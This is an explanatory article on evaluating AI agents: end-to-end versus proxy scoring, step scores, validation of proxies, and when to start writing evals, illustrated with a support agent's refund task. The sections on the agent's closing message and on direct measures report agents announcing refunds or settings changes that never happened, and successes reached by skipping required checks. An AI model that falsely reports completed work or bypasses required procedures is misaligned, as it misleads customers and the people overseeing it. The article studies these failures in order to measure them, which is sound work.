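# Evaluating AI agents end to end, early and throughout development

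## What an agent evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. Companies use agents to handle support requests, fix software and operate websites. An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that gives an AI system an input and scores what it does. If a system only answers questions, the eval scores its answers. An agent also changes files, orders and bookings, and its user usually cares more about those changes than about the accompanying text.

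End-to-end evaluation means running the whole agent on a whole task and scoring the result the user wanted. That result is often slow or awkward to measure, so developers use a proxy measure instead, such as how closely the agent's reply resembles a stored good reply or how often the agent picks the right tool.

Two pieces of advice recur in what AI companies publish on the subject: score the whole job, and start scoring early in development and keep revising the tests. The second appears in OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, an undated guide that lists waiting until release among the common mistakes, and again in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026. On the first, Anthropic is the firmer of the two, since OpenAI warns against relying solely on generic text scores but fills its own agent examples mostly with checks on tool choice. (OpenAI's guide also points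 readers to a hosted Evals platform, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 30 November 2026. The advice does not depend on it.)

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The result is the prompt.
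2. The model reads the prompt and generates either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. When the model produces a message and no further tool call, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls before step 4. The programmer Simon Willison summarizes the process by saying that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

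Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the steps, and uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code. A tester can therefore write down a workflow's steps in advance but can only guess at an agent's.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, puts the loop into notation. Leaving out a validation step, it comes to this. At step *t* the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment Eₜ, retrieves some memory mₜ, and draws an action from the model:

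aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ)

Executing the action produces a new environment:

Eₜ₊₁ = Exec(Eₜ, aₜ)

Those two lines show most of what makes agents harder to test than question-answering systems. The "~" means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with a set of customer-service tests that use simulated customers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. The chance that it would complete the same task eight times out of eight was about 25%. Current models do far better, but one run of one task is still very little evidence of how well an agent performs.

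Every action an agent takes changes what it sees next. If it looks up the wrong order at step two, the steps that follow may all be sensible responses to the wrong order. A test therefore needs an environment for the agent to act on, such as a database, file system or website, and a way to reset that environment before the next attempt.

An agent can give a good final answer after a bad run. *AgentAtlas* (2026) points out that whether an answer is acceptable may depend on how the agent reached it, for instance whether it asked for confirmation before a sensitive action.

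### A refund, and the words for testing it

*Evaluating Agents with ADK*, Google's tutorial for its agent-building toolkit, includes a small support agent that will serve as the example from here on. A customer with the ID CUST001 writes that order ORD-102 arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The order was for a USB-C cable and a phone case, $35 in all. The agent has tools that look up a customer's purchases and issue refunds by reading and writing the shop's database.

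A *task* is one test case with a defined starting state, instructions and success criteria. Here the starting state is a database in which ORD-102 has arrived and nobody has refunded it. The instructions are the customer's message and the shop's refund policy, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up with a $35 refund for that order and no other change. Each attempt by the agent is a *trial*. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial: the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned and the agent's output. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which for this agent is the contents of the shop's database.

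A *grader* scores some aspect of a trial. It can be code, a person, or a language model, which is then called a *model judge*. One task can have several graders. In Anthropic's illustrative refund task, code checks that the support ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed. Code also checks the transcript to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, and sent the customer a confirmation, and it enforces a ten-turn limit. A model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic uses this example to show the available types of grader and expects most real tasks to need fewer.

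An agent evaluation involves two pieces of software with similar names. The *agent harness* turns a model into an agent by supplying the prompts and tools and running the loop that Bolin describes. The *eval harness* runs the test. It sets up the database, starts and records the trials, applies the graders and adds up the scores. A score always measures the model and the agent harness together. If a developer rewrites the description of the refund tool and the success rate rises, the agent has improved even though the model is the same.

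### "Your refund is done"

If a trial ends with the message "Your refund is done," the message is part of the transcript, and the refund record, if there is one, is part of the outcome. The loop doesn't check that the two agree, because it stops when the model writes a message and calls no more tools, whatever the message contains.

An agent's account of what it did fails to match the final state often enough to matter. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's check of the final state had marked 1,730 of them as failures. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of the failed runs ended with a message announcing a completed action, such as a refund of $686 that the database did not contain. Because most runs succeeded, these were roughly one in ten of all runs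 in the two domains.

Advani found these messages by searching for phrases like "successfully" and "all set", and human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The benchmark also fails runs in which the agent did most of the job but got one detail wrong, so some of the messages were presumably true in part. The share of failures with such a message ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Newer models have replaced both, and a team that wants the figure for its own agent will have to measure it.

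Sometimes even a careful reader of the transcript would miss the failure. In one case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, the user wanted an email autoreply turned off. The agent found the right mail account and called the right tool, but passed the setting as the text "False" instead of the logical value False. The tool returned no error, but the autoreply stayed on because many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true. The agent's closing message still reported success and quoted the returned value and a timestamp as evidence. Only a check of the stored value, including its type, could catch this failure.

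### From remote measures to direct ones

A grader could examine several things, from the wording of a reply to whether the customer has her money back. The table orders five of them from the least to the most direct.

| Measure | What the grader examines | A bad refund that could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to a reference reply | The words of the agent's reply against those of a stored good reply | A fluent confirmation with no refund behind it |
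| Correct next tool call | One call and its arguments, at a given point in the conversation | A correct order lookup, after which the agent never issues the refund |
| Correct sequence of calls | The whole list of calls against an expected list | The expected calls, with a refund that failed inside the payment system |
| Correct final database state | The order and refund records against the expected ones | The right refund, issued without the identity check that the shop requires |
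| Customer's problem solved | Whether the customer got the money and had no need to write again | In principle none, but the evidence comes late and is hard to collect |

Some proxies are closer to the result than others. The database record is a proxy for money on the customer's card, but it is a much closer one than the wording of the reply, and for most purposes a tester can treat it as the result itself.

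Google's tutorial scores one trial at two points on the scale. The agent looked up the purchases and issued the refund with the expected arguments, so it scored 1.0 on tool calls, a criterion that ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* defines as an exact match with the expected list. The same trial scored 0.56 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the agent's reply shares with a stored reply. The stored reply happened to include the customer's purchase history, and the agent's did not. The pass mark was 0.5, so the trial passed narrowly, and a correct refund with a shorter message could have failed.

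Checks on the next tool call are popular because they are quick to write and easy to automate. OpenAI divides them into tool selection (did the agent choose the order lookup?) and "data precision" (did it pass the right order ID?). Xu scores a whole test suite by dividing the number of steps with the right tool by the total number of steps, which gives a step that transfers money the same weight as any other.

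Google and Anthropic differ on whether to grade the order of an agent's tool calls. For actions that move money, Google holds that the order is as important as the result, since verification should come before a refund. Anthropic has found fixed sequences too rigid, because agents regularly reach a correct result by a route that the test's designers had not thought of. These positions are fairly close. If the shop's policy requires verification first, that order is part of the job, and a grader should check it. The order in which the agent reads two records usually doesn't matter.

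τ-bench works at the level of the database. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final state, and then defined the score as a product:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as the amount of money saved, and 0 otherwise. A trial succeeds only if both factors are 1. The agent can take any steps to reach that result and use any wording that includes those facts.

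Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good trial, since an agent could issue a return that the customer never confirmed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call such a trial a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. According to Advani, they found procedural violations in 27–78% of τ-bench's reported successes. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the range is wide and the method relies partly on model judges, but even 27% is too high for a shop to ignore if the skipped procedure is an identity check. A state check can also fail a good trial. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the test scored the trial as a failure.

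Some companies have a commercial version of the measure in the last row of the table. Anthropic mentions support services that charge only for successful resolutions, which gives the seller a reason to count them carefully. During development, asking people whether a conversation was satisfactory is a poor substitute for measuring success. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations from τ²-bench without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating carried no information about success.

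These raters read conversations with simulated customers, and none of them was expecting a $35 refund. A real customer might give a different rating a week later, after checking her bank statement. But on the day of the conversation, she would have little more to go on than the polite message the raters saw, which said the refund was done.

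## Deciding whether a proxy measure can be trusted

A developer who changes the refund agent's prompt wants to know quickly whether the change helped. Running the whole job requires a database, a simulated customer and several trials of each task, while scoring the next tool call requires only a stored conversation and one query to the model. The tool-call score is useful as long as it rises and falls with the agent's ability to handle refunds.

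Four problems commonly weaken the link between a proxy measure and end-to-end performance. The test may undo the agent's mistakes before they cause harm. It may accept only one of several good routes, or average a few hard steps with many easy ones. A team may also tune the agent to the proxy until a higher score no longer means better end-to-end performance.

### Scoring each step from a corrected history

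To score single steps, a tester usually takes a recorded conversation that went well, cuts it off before each of the agent's decisions and has the model produce the next one. A grader compares the model's answer with the recording. For the following decision, the tester gives the model the recorded history again, regardless of its previous answer. Researchers call this using a gold history, or teacher forcing. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it loses one point but has the right order in its history at the next step, whereas in a real run it would have gone on to refund the wrong order.

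Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured how much testing a model on a correct history can hide. They built chains of up to eight tool calls in which each tool turns one number into another, and the model must choose the next tool by whether its current number is odd or even. They scored each model on the same chains, once with a correct history of earlier calls and once with the model's own. On six-call chains, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, got 57% of its calls right with the correct history and 18% with its own, while ALLaM 2 7B got 48% and 15%. Scores with the correct history fell only slowly as the chains grew, so longer prompts explain little of the gap.

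Much of the collapse in accuracy came from calls that correctly used a wrong number from an earlier call. After one wrong call, the model cannot work out the number that the answer key expects, because that number depends on constants the model never sees. None of the 869 calls that followed an error matched the key. Noorain and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, giving credit for any call that followed correctly from the number the model had. With this scoring, an earlier error lowered later accuracy by 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM, with wide margins of error. If an agent looks up the wrong order and then refunds it correctly, the customer still gains nothing, but the developer can learn from this kind of scoring that the fault lies in the lookup.

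In more realistic tasks, mistakes may also make an agent's later decisions worse, for example when it misjudges its progress because of something it wrote earlier. Based on a manual reading of failed runs, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) puts the share of such failures at roughly 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). These are rough estimates, since it is often a matter of opinion which step was wrong.

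A corrected history is the right choice when evaluating one component of an agent. *TRACER* (2026) tests a retriever, the part of an agent that picks which tools to show the model. Its main test adds the correct call to the history after every step, so one bad selection cannot affect the next. A separate test lets the agent run freely for up to 20 steps. A good result on the main test is evidence about the retriever but provides little evidence about the whole agent.

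### Twenty dependent steps

Suppose a job takes 20 steps and any error that the agent fails to repair ruins it. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p* and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of finishing is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))²⁰

In runs of 20 steps, Agent A gets 96% of its steps right and never repairs an error, so it finishes 0.96²⁰ = 44% of its runs. Agent B gets 95% right but repairs half of its errors, which leaves an unrepaired error in 2.5% of steps, so it finishes 0.975²⁰ = 60%. A customer would be better off with B, even though A has the higher step score.

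Without any repairs, B would finish only 36% of its runs, so a step score that is one point lower can reduce task success by eight points. *UItron* (2025), which describes an agent that operates screens, reports the same pattern in real scores. Step success and task success rose together across models, but the gaps in task success were much larger.

Repairing half of its errors may be unrealistic for some agents, but B needs to repair only 20% to match A. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a model judge to mark the errors of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on τ²-bench and on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. The agent made at least one error in 96% of the τ²-bench runs and 79% of the BFCL runs, and it later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps. At that rate, A and B would be practically tied. Stronger agents may well repair more.

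A more accurate model can be worse at fixing its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites an experiment on reasoning problems in which GPT-3.5 got 66% right at first and then fixed 26.8% of its errors unaided. The strongest model in the comparison got 94% right at first and fixed 16.7% of its errors. It was still far ahead after the repairs, at about 95% against 75%. Repairs can reverse a ranking by step score only when the scores are close, as they usually are when a developer compares two versions of the same agent.

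The formula assumes that all steps are equally important and all errors are independent. Neither assumption holds for a refund task. A clumsy greeting does almost no harm, but refunding the wrong order fails the whole task.

### One recorded path among several

A recording shows only one way to do a task. The step score in *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, counts an action as correct only if it matches the recorded action at the same step. If the recording shows a tap on the app's back arrow and the agent uses the phone's back button, the score marks the agent's action wrong, even if both lead to the same screen. *Act2Intention* acknowledges this limitation, uses the step score for diagnosis, and measures results by whether the agent completes the task.

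An early example from web agents shows how far a proxy measure can distort a comparison. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested two agents on Mind2Web, a collection of over 2,000 web tasks with recorded human actions. One was their own agent, SeeAct, which ran on GPT-4V. The other was FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model trained further on Mind2Web's recordings. FLAN-T5-XL had the better step score in all three test sets, at 39–54% against 32–40%. They then ran 90 of the tasks on live websites, with a person watching to prevent harmful actions and judge the result. SeeAct completed 34 tasks and FLAN-T5-XL 8.

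On the same 90 tasks, a grader that required the recorded action at every step would have passed SeeAct 3 times. Zheng and colleagues put the discrepancy down mainly to tasks that allow several workable plans. SeeAct could also recover from mistakes. In one case it noticed that a phone number was in the wrong format and set out to correct it. FLAN-T5-XL had probably learned the habits of the people who made the recordings, which helps on a test that consists of more of their recordings. (Text-only GPT-4 also had a worse step score than FLAN-T5-XL and did better live, but 12 tasks against 8 is too small a difference to mean much.)

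Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, proved a bound that covers both the path problem and the history problem. It uses four quantities:

- *M* is the step score, the probability that the agent's action matches the recorded one.
- *η* is the probability that the agent chooses a different action that is also valid.
- *H* is the maximum number of steps.
- *C* is the largest factor by which the agent visits any screen more often than the recordings do. Its lowest possible value is 1.

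The probability *J* that the agent completes the task then satisfies

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

The bracketed term is the agent's true rate of wrong actions on the recorded screens, which the step score only partly reveals. For a 20-step task with a step score of 0.96 and C = 1, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 20% if every unmatched action is wrong, but 80% if three quarters of the unmatched actions are valid alternatives. Doubling C lowers the 80% guarantee to 60%, because the agent spends more of its time on screens where the recordings provide little evidence about its behavior.

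The bound is not useful for predicting an agent's success rate. Phone agents often have step scores of 50–75%, and at that level the right-hand side is usually far below zero. The proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, which is a strong assumption for an agent that makes mistakes. The bound does show that two agents with equal step scores can differ widely in success, and it identifies two hidden quantities that may explain the difference.

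Test designers can reduce the path problem by accepting more routes. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, collects several people's recordings of each task and merges matching screens into a graph. The agent passes if it follows any connected route through the graph to the final screen and then declares the task finished. A good route outside the graph still fails. Recordings also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated recorded path.

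### Easy turns and hard turns

Most turns in a support conversation are messages, but the agent does the work the customer asked for through a few tool calls. A study from Dialpad, a business communications company, shows that averaging scores over both can be misleading. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether training that raises an agent's next-turn score also helps it complete more jobs.

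They started from 130 customer-support workflows, each with a policy, a set of tools and one or more customer goals. Two copies of GPT-5 acted out 1,800 conversations, one as the customer and one as the agent. Two other models checked the results, and Laskar and colleagues kept the 1,027 conversations that both approved. They then fine-tuned four small open models, which means that they trained them further on examples of good agent turns. For testing they used 84 separate conversations containing 542 next-action examples, of which 376 were messages and 166 were tool calls. They scored each model before and after fine-tuning under five protocols:

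1. **Text similarity.** The model writes each message from the correct history, and code compares it with the recorded message using ROUGE-1.
2. **Turn success.** A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether each of the 542 actions is right, again from the correct history.
3. **Strict tool match.** Code checks whether the model chose exactly the recorded tool and arguments in the 166 tool calls.
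4. **Replay.** The model works through each conversation from its own history, while a simulated customer delivers the recorded lines. A wrong tool call returns an error, and the model gets up to two retries. The workflow counts as complete if the model reaches the end with no unresolved tool error.
5. **Holistic judgment.** Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each replay and decides whether the agent achieved the customer's whole goal without tool errors or policy violations.

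The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns count the 77 workflows that needed a tool.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Turn success, all turns (%) | Turn success, messages only (%) | Turn success, tool calls only (%) | Exact tool calls (%) | Workflows completed in replay | Workflows passed by the holistic judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.6 → 49.8 | 29.2 → 50.7 | 32.4 → 61.4 | 21.7 → 26.5 | 3.6 → 13.9 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
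| Qwen3 14B | 12.9 → 50.5 | 37.1 → 54.6 | 41.8 → 64.4 | 26.5 → 32.5 | 5.4 → 18.1 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.6 → 46.9 | 20.1 → 41.1 | 24.7 → 50.8 | 9.6 → 19.3 | 3.0 → 0.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.0 → 49.4 | 27.5 → 44.5 | 33.8 → 56.9 | 13.3 → 16.3 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Fine-tuning raised average turn success across the four models from 28.5% to 47.7%, but the best model completed only 8 of 77 workflows, and the holistic judge passed none. A team that tracked only turn success would have concluded that the fine-tuning worked.

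The average rose because most of the turns were messages, and messages were what the models learned. Message turns improved by 25 points and tool turns by 6. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, since its overall turn success doubled while its exact tool calls fell from 3% to zero. (The model judge thought that its tool calls had improved. The two graders disagree even about the direction of the change, and only someone who read the calls could settle it.)

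Laskar and colleagues attribute the gap between turn scores and completed workflows to the corrected history, which stops early errors from spreading. That is probably part of the cause, but their tool scores suggest a simpler one. Even with a perfect history, the best model made the exact call 18% of the time, and a workflow needed about two calls on average. Such an agent will fail most workflows whether or not its errors spread, and a developer who looked only at the tool scores would have expected this. The study is therefore strong evidence against averaging scores over different kinds of turns. The comparison by Noorain and colleagues is cleaner evidence on the effect of a corrected history.

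The turn score ranked the four fine-tuned models in an order that agrees with the number of workflows they completed. But it made the improvement look large when the agents still could not do the job.

The replay results may be too harsh, because the replay required the recorded tool call exactly, so a valid alternative counted as an error, and the simulated customer could not answer a question that the recorded agent had not asked. Every cell in the holistic column is zero, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning brought the agents any closer to success. All the conversations were synthetic and came from one company's support domain, and the models, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, are far weaker than the best current agents. Teams that use a frontier model can borrow the study's design but shouldn't expect the same results.

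The same dilution occurs outside customer support. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on phone recordings in which clicks make up 69% of the actions (*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*). An average score across steps in data like that mostly measures clicking. A simple fix is to report a separate score for each kind of step, and another for the steps that change something.

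### When the measure becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Any proxy differs from the real goal somewhere, and optimizing for the proxy tends to favor behavior that raises the score without serving the goal. For example, if a developer kept rewriting the refund agent's prompt to raise its ROUGE-1 score against Google's stored reply, which lists past purchases, the agent would end up listing past purchases to customers who want refunds.

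Yang and colleagues saw a version of this while training phone agents. They rewarded the agent for each action that matched a recording, and trained some models with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model and others without it. The training reward rose similarly in both groups, but the models trained without the penalty got worse on separate tests while their reward kept rising.

The penalty also made the step score a better proxy for success on whole tasks. Yang and colleagues compared the step scores of versions of the agent saved during training with their success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out whole tasks on a working Android system. The correlation was 0.89 for versions trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it.

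The damage was limited. The final 3-billion-parameter agent completed 25.2% of the AndroidWorld tasks with the penalty and 21.7% without it, a difference of about four tasks. The step score on recordings kept out of training also fell, so a team watching it would have had a warning. A team that tunes its prompts against one fixed set of conversations gets no such warning unless it sets some conversations aside.

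### Where proxies do work

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and concluded that task success should become the standard measure for comparing agents. Hardly anyone in this literature argues the opposite, but researchers still use proxies because they require few resources and are reproducible. A stored conversation needs no reset and will be the same next month, whereas Zheng and colleagues needed a person to watch every live run.

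Some proxies track success closely. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated apps that an agent can complete reliably only by consulting the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to return "the shirt I bought last week" when the order history contains several shirts. Interaction recall, the share of the necessary questions that the agent asked, was 100% on the tasks that agents completed and 37–40% on the tasks that they failed.

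That link is partly built in, because Chen and colleagues removed information from the tasks so that the agent would have to ask for it. An agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it had all the information from the start, but only 12.8% when the simulated user refused to provide it. Getting the answers is therefore close to necessary but not sufficient. If the agent hasn't asked which shirt, a developer can expect the run to fail and might even stop it early, but a run can still fail in many other ways after the agent has asked. This makes the proxy good for rejecting a version of an agent, but a poor basis for approving one.

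Step scores work best when the agent has few chances to recover from mistakes. *OpenCUA* (2025), which presents open models and data for computer-use agents, scores single steps but accepts several valid actions at each. Its step score correlated clearly with success in real runs capped at 15 steps. A tight cap leaves few steps for correcting mistakes, so getting each step right the first time matters more.

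It also helps to keep the agent's own earlier actions and reasoning in the prompt. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this while following a recording, and stops at the first action that differs from the recorded one. Across the models tested, this measure accounted for 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, compared with 47% and 40% for two ordinary step scores. Qu and colleagues tried a similar idea on six models and found a smaller gain, from 48% to 62%, so the near-perfect fit has appeared only in the study that introduced the measure. Both methods still rely on a recorded path, so they miss whatever the recording leaves out.

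### Validating a proxy

None of these works sets out a general procedure for validating a proxy, but several of them compared their own proxy with real runs, and a development team can do the same:

1. **Collect several versions of the agent**, preferably six or more. They should differ in the ways that future versions will differ, such as the prompt, the tool descriptions and the model. Include at least one that is known to be bad.
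2. **Score every version both ways** on the same tasks, with the proxy and end to end.
3. **Compare the rankings.** Count the pairs of versions that the two measures put in the same order, and set aside pairs whose end-to-end results are too close to call.
4. **Compare the direction of changes.** For each change to the agent, check whether both measures moved the same way and whether the sizes were at all similar.
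5. **Read the disagreements.** Look at transcripts with a high proxy score and a failed result, and at those with a low score and a good result.
6. **Repeat the comparison** after each major change of model, and after any long period of tuning against the proxy.

The six models that Qu and colleagues tested are a good worked example of step 3. The step score is the share of a model's actions that matched a recording when the model was given a corrected history.

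| Model | Step score (%) | AndroidWorld success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 52.0 |

The step score correctly orders 11 of the 15 possible pairs of the six models. Two of the four wrong pairs are among the top three models, whose success rates differ by about one task and are best treated as a tie. The third is the two Qwen3 models, which are about five tasks apart, a gap that could also be chance. The fourth is a real failure that would lead a team using the step score to pick the wrong model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a slightly better step score than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking but completes 13% of the tasks, compared with 52%.

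The rank correlation alone would not have revealed the misordered pair. It was 0.66, which could easily arise by chance with only six models, even though it sounds respectable. When Qu and colleagues kept the model's own history in the prompt wherever its action matched the recording, the correlation rose to 0.77 and the pair was ranked correctly.

Almost any proxy can separate a very weak agent from a very strong one, so comparing versions that vary widely in quality will inflate the correlation. Most decisions during development are between two versions that differ by one prompt or one tool description, which is why step 4 is worth the effort. In the Dialpad study, turn success would pass a comparison of rankings among the fine-tuned models but fail a comparison of changes, because four large gains in turn success came with no workflow that satisfied the holistic judge.

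A proxy that passes has been validated only for the versions of the agent it was tested on. In the tool-call chains that Noorain and colleagues built, the corrected history made Llama 3.1 8B look about three times as accurate at six calls as it was in its own runs. It made no difference for Qwen3.6 27B, which made no errors in 298 steps of its own runs. Llama 3.3 70B seemed unaffected by its own earlier errors at four calls, mainly because most of its few errors came at the last call, with no later calls to affect. At six calls it lost 19% of its accuracy. A team that had validated the step score on the 70B model with short tasks would have had to validate it again when the tasks got longer.

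## Deciding when to start and what to test first

A team can validate a proxy only by comparing it with end-to-end results, so it eventually has to build some whole tasks. AI companies advise doing this early in development but are less clear about what "early" means. Two well-known teachers of AI evaluation advise against writing evals for a feature before building it.

### What AI companies recommend

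Anthropic recommends starting with 20–50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. In its experience, teams put the work off because they think they need hundreds. Anthropic has two main reasons for not waiting:

- **Early changes have large effects.** A new prompt or tool often makes an obvious difference to a young agent, and even a small set of tasks will show it.
- **Success criteria become harder to recover.** At the start, a requirement such as "refund damaged orders up to $100" translates directly into a test. A team that waits until the agent is live has to work out from its behavior what it was supposed to do.

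Writing test tasks also exposes vague requirements. Two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about whether the refund agent should return the shipping fee, and they may not notice until one of them has to write down the expected database state. Anthropic suggests basing the first tasks on the checks developers already do by hand before each release. If the agent is live, developers can also use bug reports and support requests, starting with the failures that hurt users most.

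Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an agent that answers research questions by sending several other agents to search the web in parallel. Its developers started with about 20 queries that represented real use, and these often showed clearly whether a change had helped. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a prompt change that raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, which on 20 queries would be a rise from 6 successes to 16. A five-point improvement would be only one more success, which is far too little to rely on.

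Anthropic's evals missed at least one serious problem. People who tried the agent noticed that it tended to pass over better sources, such as academic PDFs, in favor of content farms, which publish pages designed to rank high in search results. The developers then added guidance on source quality to the prompts.

OpenAI tells developers to "evaluate early and often" and to write narrow tests at every stage. Its *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends that a small team of engineers and domain experts first write down what success looks like at each step of the job. The team then reviews 50–100 outputs from an early version of the system, groups the errors into types and counts each type.

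Amazon has published similar guidance in *Evaluating Deep Agents using LangSmith on AWS* (Singh, 2026), a post co-written with LangChain, which sells eval tools. The post credits Anthropic's guide as one of its two main sources, so it adds little independent support.

The case for starting early rests mostly on testimony like this from companies that sell models (Anthropic and OpenAI) or tools (LangChain). None of these accounts compares teams that started early with similar teams that started late. The argument about large effects needs little evidence, because a jump from 6 successes to 16 is easy to see. The claim that evals get harder to build over time is plausible, but it depends on experience that outsiders cannot check.

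Most of the advice also assumes that an agent already exists, since a team cannot collect real failures or review outputs without one. In practice, "early" usually means as soon as there is something to run. Anthropic acknowledges that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition. It says this approach stops working after the prototype stage, when the agent is in production, users complain that it has got worse, and the developers have no way to check.

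### OpenAI's numerical targets

OpenAI warns against relying solely on text scores such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, but its own examples include numerical targets. For a system that summarizes transcripts, the target is at least 0.40 on ROUGE-L, which also measures overlap with a reference text. For a system that answers questions about documents, the target is at least 0.85 for context recall, the share of the relevant information it retrieves.

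Both examples technically follow the rule, because OpenAI pairs ROUGE-L with a coherence score from a model judge, and context recall with a target of 70% positive ratings. But OpenAI does not explain why it set the thresholds at 0.40 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for context recall, so a developer who copies them will not know whether passing means the summaries or answers are useful.

The summarization example also fits poorly with the advice on timing, because it requires a held-out set of 1,000 transcripts with reference summaries. Few teams have such a set at the start, and a team that thinks it needs one is likely to delay its evals for the reason Anthropic describes.

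### Writing evals before features

Eval-driven development means writing evals for a planned ability first, then changing the agent until it passes them. Anthropic recommends the practice, and OpenAI uses the term for its advice to evaluate early. But Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught a course on evals to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, answer "Generally no" in *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025).

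Husain and Shankar argue that programmers can mostly predict how conventional software will fail, whereas a language model can fail in endless ways. A team that writes its evaluators first will therefore spend time on failures that never happen and miss real ones. They recommend building a rough version, reading its transcripts to find and count the failures, and only then writing evaluators for those that matter.

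A wrong guess about what to test can waste a lot of work. The longer guide, *AI Evals*, estimates that a model judge requires at least 100 labeled examples and weekly maintenance. Many early failures need no evaluator, because the developers never told the model what they wanted. If the refund agent's messages are too long, the developers should first add a line to the prompt asking for short ones.

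They also argue that people change their minds about what makes an output good as they read more outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. Suppose a support agent passes certain refunds to a human, as the shop's policy requires. The team may realize only after reading several conversations that these handoffs frustrate customers. An eval written in advance would have rewarded the agent for following the policy.

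This criticism mostly doesn't apply to one way Anthropic uses early evals. Anthropic often builds features that work only "well enough" with current models, as a bet on what models will be able to do in a few months. When a new model comes out, a suite that the agent mostly fails today shows which of those bets were right. To use evals this way, a team needs a fixed set of tasks before the agent can do the job.

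The two sides would still give different advice to a shop that plans to let its refund agent handle exchanges. Anthropic would have the team write tasks straight away, such as one where a customer wants a phone case in another color and the database should end up with one return and one new order. Husain and Shankar would have the team build a rough version and read some conversations first.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the test checks for success rather than a particular failure. The final database will be wrong whether the agent picked the wrong color, forgot the return or stopped halfway, and the test's writer did not have to foresee any of these errors. Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints "where you know exactly what success looks like", such as a rule never to mention competitors. In *AI Evals*, they also suggest testing an assistant that manages contacts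 by asking it to create a contact and checking that the database contains exactly one matching record, which is a test a team could write before the assistant exists.

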